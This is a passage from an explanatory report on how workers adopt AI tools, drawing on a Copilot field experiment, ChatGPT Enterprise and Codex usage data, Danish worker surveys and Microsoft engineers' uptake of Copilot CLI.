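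According to Dillon and colleagues, regular users saved this time while replying to about as many email conversations as before, and no more slowly. They opened about 21 fewer individual emails a week, out of roughly 157, which is consistent with reading summaries instead. They also dealt with email in fewer sittings, which gave them almost four more hours a week in email-free blocks of at least half an hour.

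### Why meetings stayed the same

Time in meetings did not change, even though people used Copilot most in Teams. Participants had spent 5.2 hours a week in Teams meetings before the experiment, and regular users' meeting time rose by an estimated 0.2 hours or so, too small a change to distinguish from zero. They also did not spend more time in Word or complete more documents.

Dillon and colleagues attribute the contrast to whether a change needs other people's agreement. People can read and sort their email however they like, so one person with Copilot can start skimming summaries right away, and email time fell in the first month. But if one of eight people in a weekly meeting has an AI that takes notes, the meeting still lasts an hour, and that person is still expected to attend. The group could shorten or cancel it only if the other seven accepted that a summary is good enough, and most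 of them had no access to the tool that writes it. The lottery winners did become slightly more likely to join meetings late or leave early, which is about the only thing one person can change alone, but the increase was half a percentage point, from about 31% of meetings.

This kind of procedural inertia can persist even when nobody in the meeting dislikes AI or is ignorant of it, because no one person has the power to replace the old routine. The consultants Orlikowski studied had a similar difficulty sharing expertise through Lotus Notes, although their firm's incentives were also an obstacle.

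Another explanation is that Copilot had opposing effects on meetings. Better notes might let people cut some meetings short, but they might also make meetings more useful, so that people move work such as brainstorming into them. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a companion report on the same experiment, found as many firms with significant falls in meeting time as with significant rises. This fits the idea that firms responded in opposite ways, but testing dozens of firms would also produce a few significant results in each direction by chance. The working paper found no change in time spent in recurring meetings and little change in the types of meeting people attended, which favours the coordination explanation.

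The results for documents fit that explanation less neatly. Dillon and colleagues found that regular users finished documents with at least one co-author about 25%, or three days, sooner, but finished documents they wrote alone no faster, even though these need no coordination. Perhaps people trusted Copilot to keep track of their colleagues' edits but not to write their own text. Joint documents also took 12 days on average, so there was more time to save.

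If coordination is the obstacle, Copilot should change meetings more in teams where more people have it. Dillon and colleagues compared workers whose share of licensed coworkers was above the median with those below it, and found no significant differences in any outcome. They suggest that changing shared routines may depend on the firm's strategy as well as on local teams. But because of the 300-licence cap, an average of only 37% of close coworkers had Copilot even in the group with more licences, so most of the people who would have had to agree to change how they met did not have it.

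## Departments and job titles: ChatGPT Enterprise customers and OpenAI's own staff

The Copilot logs recorded how many hours people spent in meetings and documents, but not what they were about. A job title is a better clue to that. According to the task exposure explanation, people use AI about as much as their work allows. If so, use should differ a lot between job titles and only a little between people who share one.

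### How much an occupation predicts

Testing this requires a measure of exposure that doesn't depend on who already uses AI. The best-known scores come from Eloundou and colleagues, who judged whether a language model could at least double a worker's speed on each task in an occupation. In the version the AI company Anthropic uses in its research on jobs, a task scores 1 if the model could provide that speedup alone, 0.5 if it would need additional software, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score depends on how many of its tasks qualify.

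Scores of this kind do predict use. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workers, found that 1.5% of people in the least exposed fifth of occupations used generative AI at work, compared with nearly a quarter in the most exposed fifth. Part of that gap may reflect differences between firms that bought AI and firms that didn't.

Bick and colleagues compared six exposure scores with the AI use that workers across the United States reported. A score from 2018, before modern chatbots, explained less than 1% of the variation between occupations, while the best score explained 53%. These figures concern occupational averages, which don't show which workers within an occupation use AI. A worker's occupation explained less than 18% of the variation between individuals, and the two exposure scores tested on individuals explained between 8% and 9%, about half as much.

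The survey also covered particular tasks. Differences between tasks explained 11% of the variation in whether workers used AI for them, and adding differences between workers raised the figure to 44%. So some people use AI across much of their work and others for hardly any of it, partly because their employers differ.

The occupations that fit the exposure scores worst suggest what else affects AI use. Based on exposure, Bick and colleagues would expect 54% of receptionists and information clerks to use generative AI, but only 7.6% did. For chief executives they would expect 52%, and 80% did. They suggest that clerical workers face barriers such as standardised procedures and restrictions on confidential data, and that people with more autonomy face fewer barriers. The survey didn't test whether this explains the gaps. Some of the gaps may also be noise, because Bick and colleagues included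 occupations with as few as 20 respondents. Construction equipment operators, for example, came out at 61% against an expected 20%.

People might also not use AI for something it can do because they would gain too little. A chatbot can draft a routine letter, but a clerk who writes one in five minutes saves at most a minute if checking the chatbot's version takes four. In *Beyond Exposure*, Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues (2026) found that exposure alone accounted for 14% of the variation in AI use between German occupations. An index that also included workers' productivity relative to their pay and the cost of using AI accounted for almost 60%. This is close to Battisti and Stoneman's argument that firms use a technology where it is profitable. However, Lindenlaub and colleagues inferred the cost of using AI partly from who had adopted it, so some of the better fit may result from how they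 built the index.

### Who the active users are

*How Organizations Use AI* compares job titles within 1,764 organisations that bought ChatGPT Enterprise, the workplace version of the chatbot. Because these organisations had all bought the same tool, the comparison removes the question of who has access. The paper covers 17.4 million messages and looks at each organisation six months after it adopted the product. OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT, employs three of the five researchers and paid the other two as contractors.

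No department dominated. At the average firm, engineers and other technical staff made up about 11% of the people active in a given week, and executives, founders and partners about 9%. Finance and marketing each made up about 5%, and sales about 4%. Many of the remaining users worked in other functions or had titles that were missing or too vague to classify. By rank, managers and directors were the largest group, at about 24%, while early-career workers and trainees made up 7%.

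The data don't show that managers are keener on AI than trainees, because the researchers could see how many active users held each kind of job, but not how many employees did. Suppose a firm has 300 engineers, of whom 60 use ChatGPT, and 30 marketers, who all use it. Engineers outnumber marketers two to one among active users, although only 20% of engineers use the tool, compared with 100% of marketers. Nobody can calculate these adoption rates without knowing the total number of employees in each role.

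The data are better suited to measuring intensity of use. Within firms, analysts and marketing staff sent more messages than average and executives sent fewer. Early-career workers and trainees sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user at their firm. They sent 13 more a week than executives, according to OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026), although many surveys report more use among leaders.

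Task exposure could explain this pattern. Analysts and marketers spend much of their time on text and data, and junior staff probably do more of the drafting. But an executive may also ask an analyst for a market summary, and the analyst may use ChatGPT to produce it. All the messages then count as the analyst's use, even though the executive's work also depended on them. The comparison also leaves out anyone who was inactive, so use can look more intensive in a role where only enthusiasts log in than in one where everybody logs in.

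Another problem with the early-career figure is that the group includes people whose job title is simply "student". The researchers used an AI model to sort job titles, and in the full set of sorted titles, "student" accounts for 61% of the category for students, trainees and interns. Some of the most active "early-career workers" may therefore be undergraduates at a university that bought the product, and their use is poor evidence of how junior employees such as accountants use it.

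### Similar tasks in different departments

Departments use ChatGPT for different things to some extent, as we would expect if job content determined use. In a smaller sample of 973 organisations and 8.7 million messages, engineers were especially likely to ask for help with debugging, finance staff with financial and tax questions, and sales and marketing staff with promotional text. Executives were more likely to ask for overviews of a topic and help with legal or regulatory questions.

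However, most of the traffic came from a few tasks that every department shares, such as writing documents, drafting messages and getting help with digital tools. More than half of all active users did some documentation or technical writing in a given week. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a Microsoft study of about 5.5 million sessions with Copilot's chatbot, similarly found that some uses are common to many jobs while others are specific to particular occupations.

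This weakens the link between exposure and job title. If a chatbot is mostly a writing aid, nearly everyone with a desk job has some exposure to it, including accountants who never log in but probably write emails. Job title is then a poor guide to who should find it useless.

The similarity may partly reflect how chats are classified, though. Bick and colleagues point out that software that sorts chats into tasks usually has no information about the user's occupation, so it tends to assign generic labels. In data from OpenAI's general chatbot, more than 15% of chats were classified as editing written materials, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that officially include that task. A lawyer who revises a contract and a marketer who revises a slogan are both editing, but a mistake in the contract might lead to a lawsuit, while one in the slogan might only make it less funny. They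 could therefore have very different reasons for trusting or avoiding the tool.

### How a few heavy users change the average

Differences between job titles are much larger for agentic tools. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied Codex, which OpenAI released in April 2025 as a programming tool. People now also use it to draft documents and analyse data. Like the ChatGPT study, this one was written entirely by OpenAI employees and paid contractors.

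Johnston and colleagues measured the share of people's combined ChatGPT and Codex output tokens (the units of text and code a model generates) that came from Codex. In June 2026, the average engineer at a customer organisation got 26.8% of their tokens from Codex, and the average legal user got 1.9%. But of all legal users' tokens combined, 17.6% came from Codex.

Both legal figures are correct. An invented example with 100 lawyers shows how they fit together. Ninety-eight lawyers use only ChatGPT and get 10,000 tokens each in a month. The other two use only Codex and get 100,000 each. The average lawyer's Codex share is the average of 98 zeros and two 100s, which is 2%. The pooled share is Codex's part of everything that the lawyers generated:

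200,000 / (980,000 + 200,000) ≈ 17%

In general, if person *i* gets *tᵢ* tokens in total and a share *sᵢ* of them from Codex, the two measures for *N* people are

average-user share = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

pooled share = (t₁s₁ + t₂s₂ + … + t_N s_N) / (t₁ + t₂ + … + t_N)

The first counts every person equally, and the second counts every token equally. They differ when people who rely more on Codex also generate more tokens overall, which they clearly do:

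| Group, June 2026 | Average user's Codex share | Pooled Codex share |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers at customer organisations | 26.8% | 88.3% |
| Legal users at customer organisations | 1.9% | 17.6% |
| OpenAI's own staff | More than 85% | 99.8% |

The average-user share better shows what a typical lawyer does, while the pooled share more closely reflects the firm's bill. A pooled share of 17.6% probably reflects heavy agent use by two or three of a firm's lawyers rather than a general move to agents.

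Across all job titles, only 17.3% of users at customer organisations had used Codex in the previous 28 days, but Codex produced 63.3% of the tokens. Even if Codex users never used ChatGPT, they must have generated at least about eight times as many tokens each as everyone else. Some of this difference is between employers. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, the most intensive tenth of customers generated 8.3 times as many tokens per active user as typical ones in June. The lawyers who use Codex heavily may therefore work at a few firms, and the figures for job titles don't adjust for this.

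One person can also distort a pooled total. In Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive said the company's heaviest user consumed about 100 billion tokens a month, as much as 1,000 colleagues using 100 million each. Tokens don't always represent useful work. Fortune (2026) described reports that staff at Meta and Amazon had given AI pointless tasks to climb internal leaderboards of token use. The average-user share is less vulnerable to such distortions because it gives each person equal weight.

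Engineers had good reasons to adopt agents first. OpenAI argues in *Enterprise signals* that existing code gives an agent clear context and that tests make the agent's output easier to verify. A lawyer who asks for a contract has no test to run and must read every clause. This explanation is about task exposure, but familiarity probably mattered too. Codex first came as a command-line tool, which people operate by typing commands into a text window, something engineers do every day and most lawyers have never done.

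The gap has started to close. Between February and the summer of 2026, the number of weekly Codex users at OpenAI's business customers grew 108-fold in legal roles and fivefold in engineering. The legal increase is less dramatic than it sounds, because a small starting number can produce a large multiple. Growth from 10 lawyers to 1,080, for example, would be 108-fold.

### How OpenAI's lawyers changed tools

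OpenAI's own staff made the same change earlier and went much further with it. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (Johnston and colleagues, 2026), the company's average engineer got most of their tokens from Codex by December 2025. In legal and recruiting, Codex's share of tokens was still close to zero in January 2026. It rose gradually to about 20% by early April, then reached about 75% within a month. By June it was above 85% for the average lawyer or recruiter.

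The late departments switched faster than the early ones, as Mansfield's late-starting railroads did. But the jump in April looks too sharp for the logistic curve Mansfield used, so something seems to have sped up the switch that month. If the share was 1% at the start of January, a logistic curve that reached 20% three months later would have reached only about 42% by early May.

One possible explanation is the company's internal effort to bring Codex into every department, with training sessions and regular rounds of feedback. Another is that the product changed. OpenAI had released a desktop app, which reached Windows in an update of 4 March. On 16 April, OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026) announced that Codex could operate other programs on a user's computer, preview spreadsheets and documents, and connect to more than 90 additional services, including Microsoft's office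 software. Staff may have had some of these features before the public did. By May, Codex had become more useful for legal work, so a lawyer who ignored it in January and used it in May had not necessarily become better informed or braver.

Fixed job content is unlikely to explain why lawyers used Codex so little at first, because their jobs were the same in May, when they used it more. But exposure rises as AI improves, so the exposure explanation could still hold if the April update raised lawyers' exposure.

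The content of the jobs may also have changed to suit the tool. OpenAI reports that over a quarter of what its staff in business functions did with Codex was engineering or coding. A recruiter, for example, might now write a small program to sort applications without any change in job title.

The figures may also overstate the change in daily work, because one long Codex task can generate more tokens than many ChatGPT questions. If a lawyer gets 10,000 tokens a month from fifty ChatGPT questions and 30,000 from a single Codex task, Codex accounts for 75% of that lawyer's tokens. The median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, but for the same reason, the amount of legal work that people handed to AI probably grew by less than that.

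Comparing legal users at different employers in the same month avoids the problem that the tool improves over time. In June 2026, the average legal user at OpenAI got more than 85% of their tokens from Codex, compared with 1.9% at OpenAI's customers, although customers could buy Codex too. Johnston and colleagues argue that if only the model's ability mattered, use would be similar wherever the same model was available. They attribute the difference to context, such as access to files and systems, managers' expectations and workers' skills.

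This gap is stronger evidence than the speed of the April jump that exposure isn't the whole explanation. Legal work at OpenAI would have to be enormously different to account for the difference between 1.9% and 85%, and its lawyers presumably also review contracts and answer questions from colleagues. The comparison is rough, though, because some customers may not have allowed their legal teams to use Codex at all, which would be a workflow constraint and not a choice by the lawyers. OpenAI's lawyers also chose to work for an AI company, and may have been unusually interested in the technology before anyone trained them.

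OpenAI is an extreme case. Johnston and colleagues describe staff who know the latest models well, can use them without limits and have strong support from their employer. They also share what works. In one week in June, 96.2% of the OpenAI staff who used Codex also used at least one "skill" (reusable instructions for a task), compared with 30.4% of Codex users at customer organisations. A new recruiter at OpenAI can start with a colleague's instructions instead of working out alone what to ask for, as recruiters elsewhere may have to.

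So the lawyers at OpenAI had more familiarity, fewer workflow constraints and probably more favourable attitudes than lawyers elsewhere. A customer that wanted its own legal team to catch up couldn't tell from their example whether to pay for training, connect Codex to its document system or hire lawyers with more favourable attitudes.

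## Danish workers in the same occupations: does knowing what AI can do lead people to use it?

OpenAI's lawyers probably knew more about AI than lawyers elsewhere, but they also had better access to it and an employer keener on its use, so we can't tell from their example how much the knowledge mattered. Surveys of Danish workers come closer to isolating its effect. Humlum and Vestergaard (2024), in *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, invited about 100,000 people to answer questions about ChatGPT between November 2023 and January 2024. About 18,000 completed the survey, and the researchers linked their answers to official records of occupation, workplace, age and earnings.

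The respondents came from 11 occupations with high task exposure, including teachers, office clerks, accountants, software developers, lawyers and journalists. About 41% had used ChatGPT for work, and the share ranged from 65% of marketing professionals to 12% of financial advisers. These levels are out of date because ChatGPT was only a year old at the time. According to *From Exposure to Adoption*, use of generative AI at work in the United States rose from 26% of workers in late 2024 to 43% in early 2026. The differences between similar workers are more useful than the levels, although those differences may have changed too.

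### Differences between people in the same job

The table shows, in percentage points, how much more or less likely people were to have used ChatGPT for work. The first column compares people in the same occupation. The second compares people who also share a workplace and attach the same importance to the same tasks. Both columns hold wealth and the other characteristics in the table constant.

| Difference between two workers | Same occupation | Same occupation, workplace and tasks |
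|---|---|---|
| A woman instead of a man | −13.8 | −11.8 |
| Ten years older | −6.8 | −4.8 |
| Ten more years in the occupation | −6.3 | −2.9 |
| Earning twice as much | +5.7 | +3.3 |

(The earnings figures convert Humlum and Vestergaard's estimates, which use the logarithm of earnings.)

Task exposure can't easily explain the second column, because these people do much the same work in the same place. Experience is a partial exception. Workers were about twice as likely to think ChatGPT saves experts less time as to think it saves them more. If they were right, an experienced accountant who didn't use the tool may have had less to gain from it than a new colleague.

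The gender gap also appears elsewhere in Europe. *From Exposure to Adoption*, which uses a 2024 survey of 35 European countries, found that men were 4 percentage points more likely to use AI at work than women with similar education, occupations and working conditions. The gap was 7.5 points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, with no clear gap in the least exposed fifth. The Danish gap may have been so large because the survey there covered only exposed occupations. The gap may also be temporary, since Bick and colleagues found much smaller gender differences in late 2025.

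Together, these characteristics still leave most of the variation unexplained. In Humlum and Vestergaard's appendix, gender, age, experience, earnings and wealth explain 9% of the variation (adjusted R²). Adding occupation and tasks raises the figure to 19%, and adding the workplace raises it to 25.5%. As in the Copilot experiment, colleagues differed a great deal for reasons the researchers couldn't observe.

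### Seeing the benefit without using the tool

Workers' beliefs about how much time ChatGPT could save them explained little of the remaining variation. When Humlum and Vestergaard added these beliefs to their analysis, the share of variation explained rose only from 25.5% to 25.8%.

People who had never used ChatGPT were almost as optimistic about it as people who had. Users thought it could halve their working time in 32.6% of their tasks, and people who had never used it thought so for 30.6%. But users planned to use ChatGPT within two weeks for 36.3% of the tasks where they saw this saving, while people who had never used it planned to do so for only 3.3%.

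Women and men also held nearly the same average beliefs about time savings, so beliefs can't explain the gender gap either. Women were less certain of their answers, and accounting for uncertainty reduced the gap from 11.8 to 10.4 points. This small reduction is hard to interpret, since people may be uncertain about a tool because they haven't used it.

Humlum and Vestergaard asked people why they didn't plan to use ChatGPT for tasks in which they thought it could halve their time. The most common answers were that they needed training (42%) and that their employer restricted its use (36%). Fewer than 9% feared being replaced or becoming dependent on the technology. The reasons varied widely by occupation, and people could give more than one:

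| Occupation | Needs training | Employer restrictions | Would enjoy work less | Fears being replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advisers | 33% | 61% | 7% | 7% |
| Software developers | 25% | 48% | 10% | 7% |
| Teachers | 66% | 5% | 24% | 5% |
| Journalists | 61% | 15% | 24% | 15% |
| Customer service staff | 37% | 16% | 21% | 24% |

The restrictions on financial advisers have an obvious purpose, since advisers handle confidential data. Teachers faced almost no restrictions but often felt unprepared. Attitudes mattered more in some jobs than the overall figures suggest, since a quarter of teachers and journalists thought ChatGPT would make their work less enjoyable. The question also missed the most sceptical people, those who considered ChatGPT's output worthless, because it covered only tasks in which people already believed that ChatGPT would save a lot of time.

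The need for training is puzzling, because anyone who can type can use ChatGPT. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that it partly reflects reluctance to try the tool, as people who had tried it were less likely to say they needed training. But 13% of users who saw a large time saving in a task said they needed training before using ChatGPT for it. Perhaps they didn't know how to fit it into their work.

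### Telling people what ChatGPT could do

These are all associations, and people may have formed their beliefs after deciding whether to use ChatGPT. Humlum and Vestergaard built an experiment into the survey to find out whether beliefs affect use.

Each person saw six tasks from their own occupation. One of the journalists' tasks, for example, was writing commentaries, columns or scripts. For each task, people said whether ChatGPT could halve the time an average worker needed without lowering the quality. A randomly chosen group of about 6,000 then saw their answers next to expert assessments, with a sentence or two explaining each one. A control group of the same size saw only a summary of their own answers. (The "expert" assessments came from a GPT model, but the researchers rated all 66 tasks themselves, agreed with it every time, and checked the ratings with Danish specialists.)

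Everyone then estimated their own time savings and said whether they planned to use ChatGPT in the next two weeks. Two weeks later, about a third of them answered a follow-up survey on what they had actually done.

Information should matter most to people who were wrong to begin with, so the researchers estimated

Y = β₀ + β₁D + β₂T + β₃(T × D)

Y is a person's later belief or use, as a share of the six tasks. T is 1 for people who saw the expert assessments and 0 for the control group. D is the person's initial error, the share of tasks they thought ChatGPT could speed up minus the share the experts picked. If a journalist picked one of the six tasks and the experts picked three, D is (1 − 3)/6, or about −0.33.

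For beliefs, β₃ was −0.149, so the information closed about 15% of the gap between workers and experts. There was also a general fall in optimism (β₂ = −0.021), perhaps because people thought the experts were overselling the technology. The combined effect on the journalist is

−0.021 + (−0.149 × −0.33) ≈ 0.03

or 3 percentage points. The experts saw potential in 33 points more of the journalist's work than the journalist did, so most of the disagreement remained.

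More than half of the change in beliefs lasted until the follow-up survey, but the information had no detectable effect on ChatGPT use. Women's beliefs initially changed more than twice as much as men's, but women didn't use ChatGPT more afterwards either. Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that obstacles such as employer restrictions and the need for training kept people from acting on what they had learned.

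That is plausible, but the experiment is a weak test of whether beliefs matter. In the control group, an increase of 1 in D went with an increase of 10.4 percentage points in the share of tasks for which people later used ChatGPT. Even if beliefs caused all of this, changing them by 15% would raise use by only about 1.5 points (0.149 × 10.4). The margin of error on the estimated effect was about 3.7 points either way, which is too wide to detect an effect that small. The experiment does make a large effect of information unlikely.

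### Three things called familiarity

Familiarity with an AI tool can mean knowing that it exists, knowing what it can do in one's own job, or having practised with it. The Danish evidence differs for each.

Almost everyone in the survey had heard of ChatGPT, so awareness can't explain who used it. Users and never-users also gave similar estimates of what it could do in their jobs, so those estimates explain little. Experience with ChatGPT is a more plausible explanation. People who had used it were eleven times as likely as never-users to plan to use it for tasks where both groups saw a large benefit. But whatever led them to try it, such as curiosity or a permissive boss, may also explain why they planned to keep using it.

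Technical knowledge of AI is different from knowing what it can do, and may even make people less keen to use it. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, tested what people knew about how AI works, where companies use it and how governments regulate it. People with lower scores were generally more willing to use AI. Most people they polled beforehand had predicted the opposite, and all 36 executives they surveyed at a European insurer said they would market AI products to customers who knew more about AI.

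In one of seven studies, 234 American undergraduates took a 25-question test and rated how far they would rely on a chatbot for four writing assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (submitting its text unedited). Each extra correct answer was associated with a rating 0.05 points lower, so ten more correct answers corresponded to a rating half a point lower. In another study, of 401 online participants, those who scored lower reported using AI tools more often over the previous six months.

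Tully and colleagues attribute this to awe. A program that can write a love poem seems magical to people who don't understand how it works, and that attracts them. People with lower scores rated AI as less capable and feared it more, so they were not simply more optimistic about it. The effect reversed for tasks that don't seem to need distinctly human qualities, where people who knew more about AI were more receptive.

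Familiarity could still raise use at work. The participants were students, consumers and members of online panels, and the tests measured general knowledge of AI. A bookkeeper may know nothing about training data but have learned exactly which spreadsheet problems a chatbot can solve. Much office work is also closer to the tasks for which the relationship reversed. The result for past use is less reliable, because careless participants who clicked at random would score badly on the test and report using tools they had never touched. The researchers screened for inattention, but even a few such people could exaggerate the link.

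### Whether training helps

If practice is what matters, training should raise AI use as long as people practise during it. There is less evidence for this than one might expect, given how much training firms buy.

*Sophistication in GenAI Use* (Hallman, Kowaleski and colleagues, 2026) examined how skilfully employees of one large firm used generative AI. It found no lasting improvement after formal training and no general improvement over time. Use was most sophisticated in strategy, digital innovation and project management. The study measured the quality of use, so training might still have led more people to use the tool.

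The way people learn may be part of the problem. *Beyond Training* (2025), a study of people using Copilot at work, found that they strongly preferred learning by doing and learning from others. A two-hour presentation offers little of either. The study also found that people felt more efficient before they felt they had mastered the tool.

However, forcing people to practise together can backfire. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) starts from the view that the bottleneck is now how people bring AI into their work, rather than access to it. It reports an experiment with 388 employees of a large American retailer, who all had the same AI tool. Pairs who had to follow a set procedure for using AI jointly produced far fewer documents, and worse ones, than people who could use it as they liked. Among the strongest individual documents, training that presented AI as a "thought partner"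 was associated with better work. These results concern what people produced with AI, not how often they used it.

For a trial at one of Europe's largest banks, described in *Moving Laggards*, Alfaro et al. (2026) planned to randomly divide about 10,000 employees into four equal groups. One would receive short training sessions, one would receive emails with incentives and examples of relevant uses, one would receive both, and one would receive neither. The main outcome is the number of messages each person sends to OpenAI's tools, and the researchers also planned to check whether any increase remained five to eight weeks later. This design can separate the effect of the training from that of the emails, which surveys of trained and untrained workers cannot do.

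*Generative AI and Technology Adoption in Organizations* (Castro et al., 2026) describes a registered trial of peer learning among loan officers. All of them receive an AI tool and standard training, and the trial tests whether help from colleagues makes a further difference.

### Employers that encourage use

By late 2024, many Danish employers had stopped restricting chatbots and begun promoting them. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports on another survey, run in November and December 2024, of 25,000 workers in the same 11 occupations at 7,000 workplaces. About 43% of employers encouraged chatbot use and only 6% banned it.

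Where employers neither encouraged chatbot use nor provided training or their own chatbot, 41% of workers had used a chatbot for work. This rose to 57% where the employer only provided its own chatbot, 69% where it only provided training, 76% where it only encouraged use, and 93% where it did all three. These figures compare people of the same occupation and gender, and of similar age and experience.

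Encouragement was associated with more AI use than training was, which is a little surprising because encouragement costs almost nothing. Some training may have aimed mainly at preventing misuse, since trained workers were especially likely to report new tasks in AI ethics and compliance. A lesson on what not to paste into a chatbot could make people more cautious about using one. Encouragement may also have reassured people who were unsure whether they were allowed to use AI. In Makridis's model, this would be clearer communication or greater psychological safety.

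Humlum and Vestergaard treat the comparison as descriptive, since nobody randomly assigned employers to encourage use. A firm might promote chatbots because its staff were already enthusiastic, and people who like AI might seek out firms that promote it. Keen users might also be more likely to notice and remember an encouraging email. To address this last problem, the researchers used coworkers' reports of the employer's policy instead of the worker's own, and the pattern held. It also held when they accounted for detailed tasks and for the firm's age, size and productivity. But none of these checks can show that the same workers would have used AI less under an employer that didn't encourage it.

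Employers' encouragement also explains differences between workplaces better than differences between colleagues. Even where employers encouraged use, supplied a chatbot and trained people, only 28% of workers used one every day, though nearly everyone had tried one. Copilot use followed the same pattern.

### A say in how work is organised

An employer's policy may apply to everyone, but some employees have more freedom to act on it. *From Exposure to Adoption* examined this by studying what strengthens the link between task exposure and AI use. It compared employees who worked in the same broad occupation, and so had the same exposure score, but differed in education or working conditions.

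A university-level education, work that involves more abstract problem-solving, and greater influence over decisions at work all strengthened the link between exposure and use, even when the study considered them together. Influence meant, for example, that managers consulted employees before setting objectives and let them help to improve how work was done. Across all workers, one standard deviation more exposure went with about 5 points more use. This increase was 1.6 points larger for employees whose influence was one standard deviation above average than for those with average influence, a modest but meaningful difference.

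Workplace training strengthened the link on its own, but the estimate became smaller and no longer statistically significant when the other conditions were included. The question covered training of any kind, so this result doesn't show whether AI courses help. Freedom to choose the order, method and speed of one's own tasks also stopped mattering once the other conditions were included. Perhaps employees who can rearrange only their own tasks still need permission to bring in a new tool, while those who help decide how the work is done can change the procedure. The survey can't establish this, because managers may also consult the people who are already most interested in new technology.

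## Microsoft's engineers: experience, coworkers and the decision to try a coding agent

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) uses Microsoft's records to follow tens of thousands of the company's software engineers from 5 January to 29 April 2026, as use of GitHub's Copilot CLI grew rapidly there. Unlike a survey taken at one moment, these records can show what was happening around engineers in the week they first tried the tool. Copilot CLI is an agentic command-line tool, like the first version of Codex. Despite its name, it is a different product from the office assistant in the 66-firm experiment.

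All three researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub. They say nobody explicitly pressured them, but that their position may have shaped their questions and interpretation. One of their recommendations, that firms make the use of such tools visible to colleagues, would also help Microsoft sell more of them.

### A list of everyone who could have started

Many studies of coding agents identify users by traces the tools leave in public code, such as a line crediting the AI, so a programmer who deletes that line counts as a non-user. The ChatGPT Enterprise data didn't show how many employees held each kind of job. By contrast, Microsoft's personnel records list every engineer, including those who never opened Copilot CLI, and its usage logs show when the others first opened it.

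Murphy-Hill and colleagues wanted everyone in the sample to face the same choice. Engineers who already had Claude Code, a rival agent made by Anthropic, had less reason to try another. The researchers left out two large divisions with broad access to it, individual licence holders elsewhere, and people who had once held a licence. They also left out anyone who had used Copilot CLI before 5 January. These exclusions make the comparison cleaner, but they probably remove some of the engineers who were keenest on agents. Two other ways of drawing the sample gave results in the same direction and order.

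The study ends just before Microsoft announced that most engineers would lose Claude Code. *Microsoft reports are exposing AI's real cost problem* (Angelo, 2026) described reports that the company was moving them to Copilot CLI. These engineers would have looked the same in the logs as people who had freely chosen Copilot CLI.

Initial use means opening Copilot CLI for the first time. An engineer counts as staying with it if they were active on at least 5 of the 14 days starting with that first use, or about half of the working days. Because this period is short, an engineer who uses the tool for two weeks and then drops it still counts as staying, and one who first tries it the day before a holiday may not.

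### The chance of starting in a given week

For each week, the researchers took the engineers who had not yet tried Copilot CLI and compared those who tried it that week with those who didn't. Once an engineer had tried it, they dropped out of the later weeks. If p is an engineer's chance of starting in a given week, the model is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = week + division + β·X + δ·S

X contains what was known about the engineer before January, such as seniority and coding activity. S is the number of their coworkers who had used Copilot CLI in the previous 14 days, and it changes weekly. The week term accounts for events that affect everyone at once, such as a public holiday. The division term accounts for lasting differences between large parts of the company, including how strongly their leaders encourage AI. The coefficients β and δ therefore come from comparing engineers in the same week and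 division.

The quantity p / (1 − p) is the odds of starting, which means the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Murphy-Hill and colleagues report their results as percentage changes in these odds, and such figures are easy to misread. Suppose that an engineer has a 2% chance of starting this week, which gives odds of 0.02/0.98, or about 0.0204. An increase of 216% multiplies the odds by 3.16, to 0.0645. The new chance is

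0.0645 / (1 + 0.0645) ≈ 0.061

or about 6%. The 2% is only an illustration, because the paper doesn't give the underlying rates.

If engineers had a constant 2% chance of starting each week, 28% would start within sixteen weeks, compared with 63% if the chance were 6%. When an outcome is already common, however, the percentage increase in its odds is larger than the percentage increase in its probability. If half of the engineers who try the tool stay with it, a 66% increase in the odds of staying raises that share to 62%, not 83%.

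The table shows the main results. It compares each group with otherwise similar engineers who had no coworkers of that kind using Copilot CLI, no recent use of an AI assistant in their code editor, or no recent pull requests. (A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged.)

| Engineer's situation | Odds of trying | Weekly chance, if otherwise 2% | Odds of staying |
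|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter or more of the people under the same manager's manager had used it | +216% | 6.1% | +66% |
| Direct manager had used it | +82% | 3.6% | +22% |
| A quarter or more of regular code reviewers had used it | +54% | 3.0% | Similar increase |
| Used the editor's assistant on 60 or more days | +83% | 3.6% | −12% to −15% |
| Used the editor's assistant on 1–14 days | +49% | 3.0% | −12% to −15% |
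| Created two or more pull requests a week | +34% | 2.7% | +31% |
| Created up to one pull request a week | +19% | 2.4% | +13% |

In this model, the effects multiply. An engineer in the first row whose direct manager had also used the tool would have 3.16 × 1.82 = 5.75 times the original odds, so a 2% weekly chance would become about 10.5%.

### Why experience helped people start but not stay

Microsoft's engineers had for years been able to use another version of GitHub Copilot, which suggests the next lines and answers questions inside the code editor. Murphy-Hill and colleagues counted the days on which each engineer had accepted a suggestion or sent a message during the thirteen weeks before January. An engineer with at least 60 such days had used it on nearly every working day.

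These engineers were much more likely to try Copilot CLI than people who hadn't used the editor's assistant. That supports the familiarity explanation, since they already knew roughly what AI could do with code. But they may also have started using the editor's assistant because they like new tools, in which case their experience partly reflects that attitude. Murphy-Hill and colleagues interpret this experience as a sign of both familiarity and openness.

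Among people who tried Copilot CLI, however, those with experience of the editor's assistant were less likely to keep using the agent. The researchers suggest that this was because they could return to a familiar assistant, already open in the editor, if the agent misunderstood a request. Engineers without that experience had to choose between learning the agent and working without AI.

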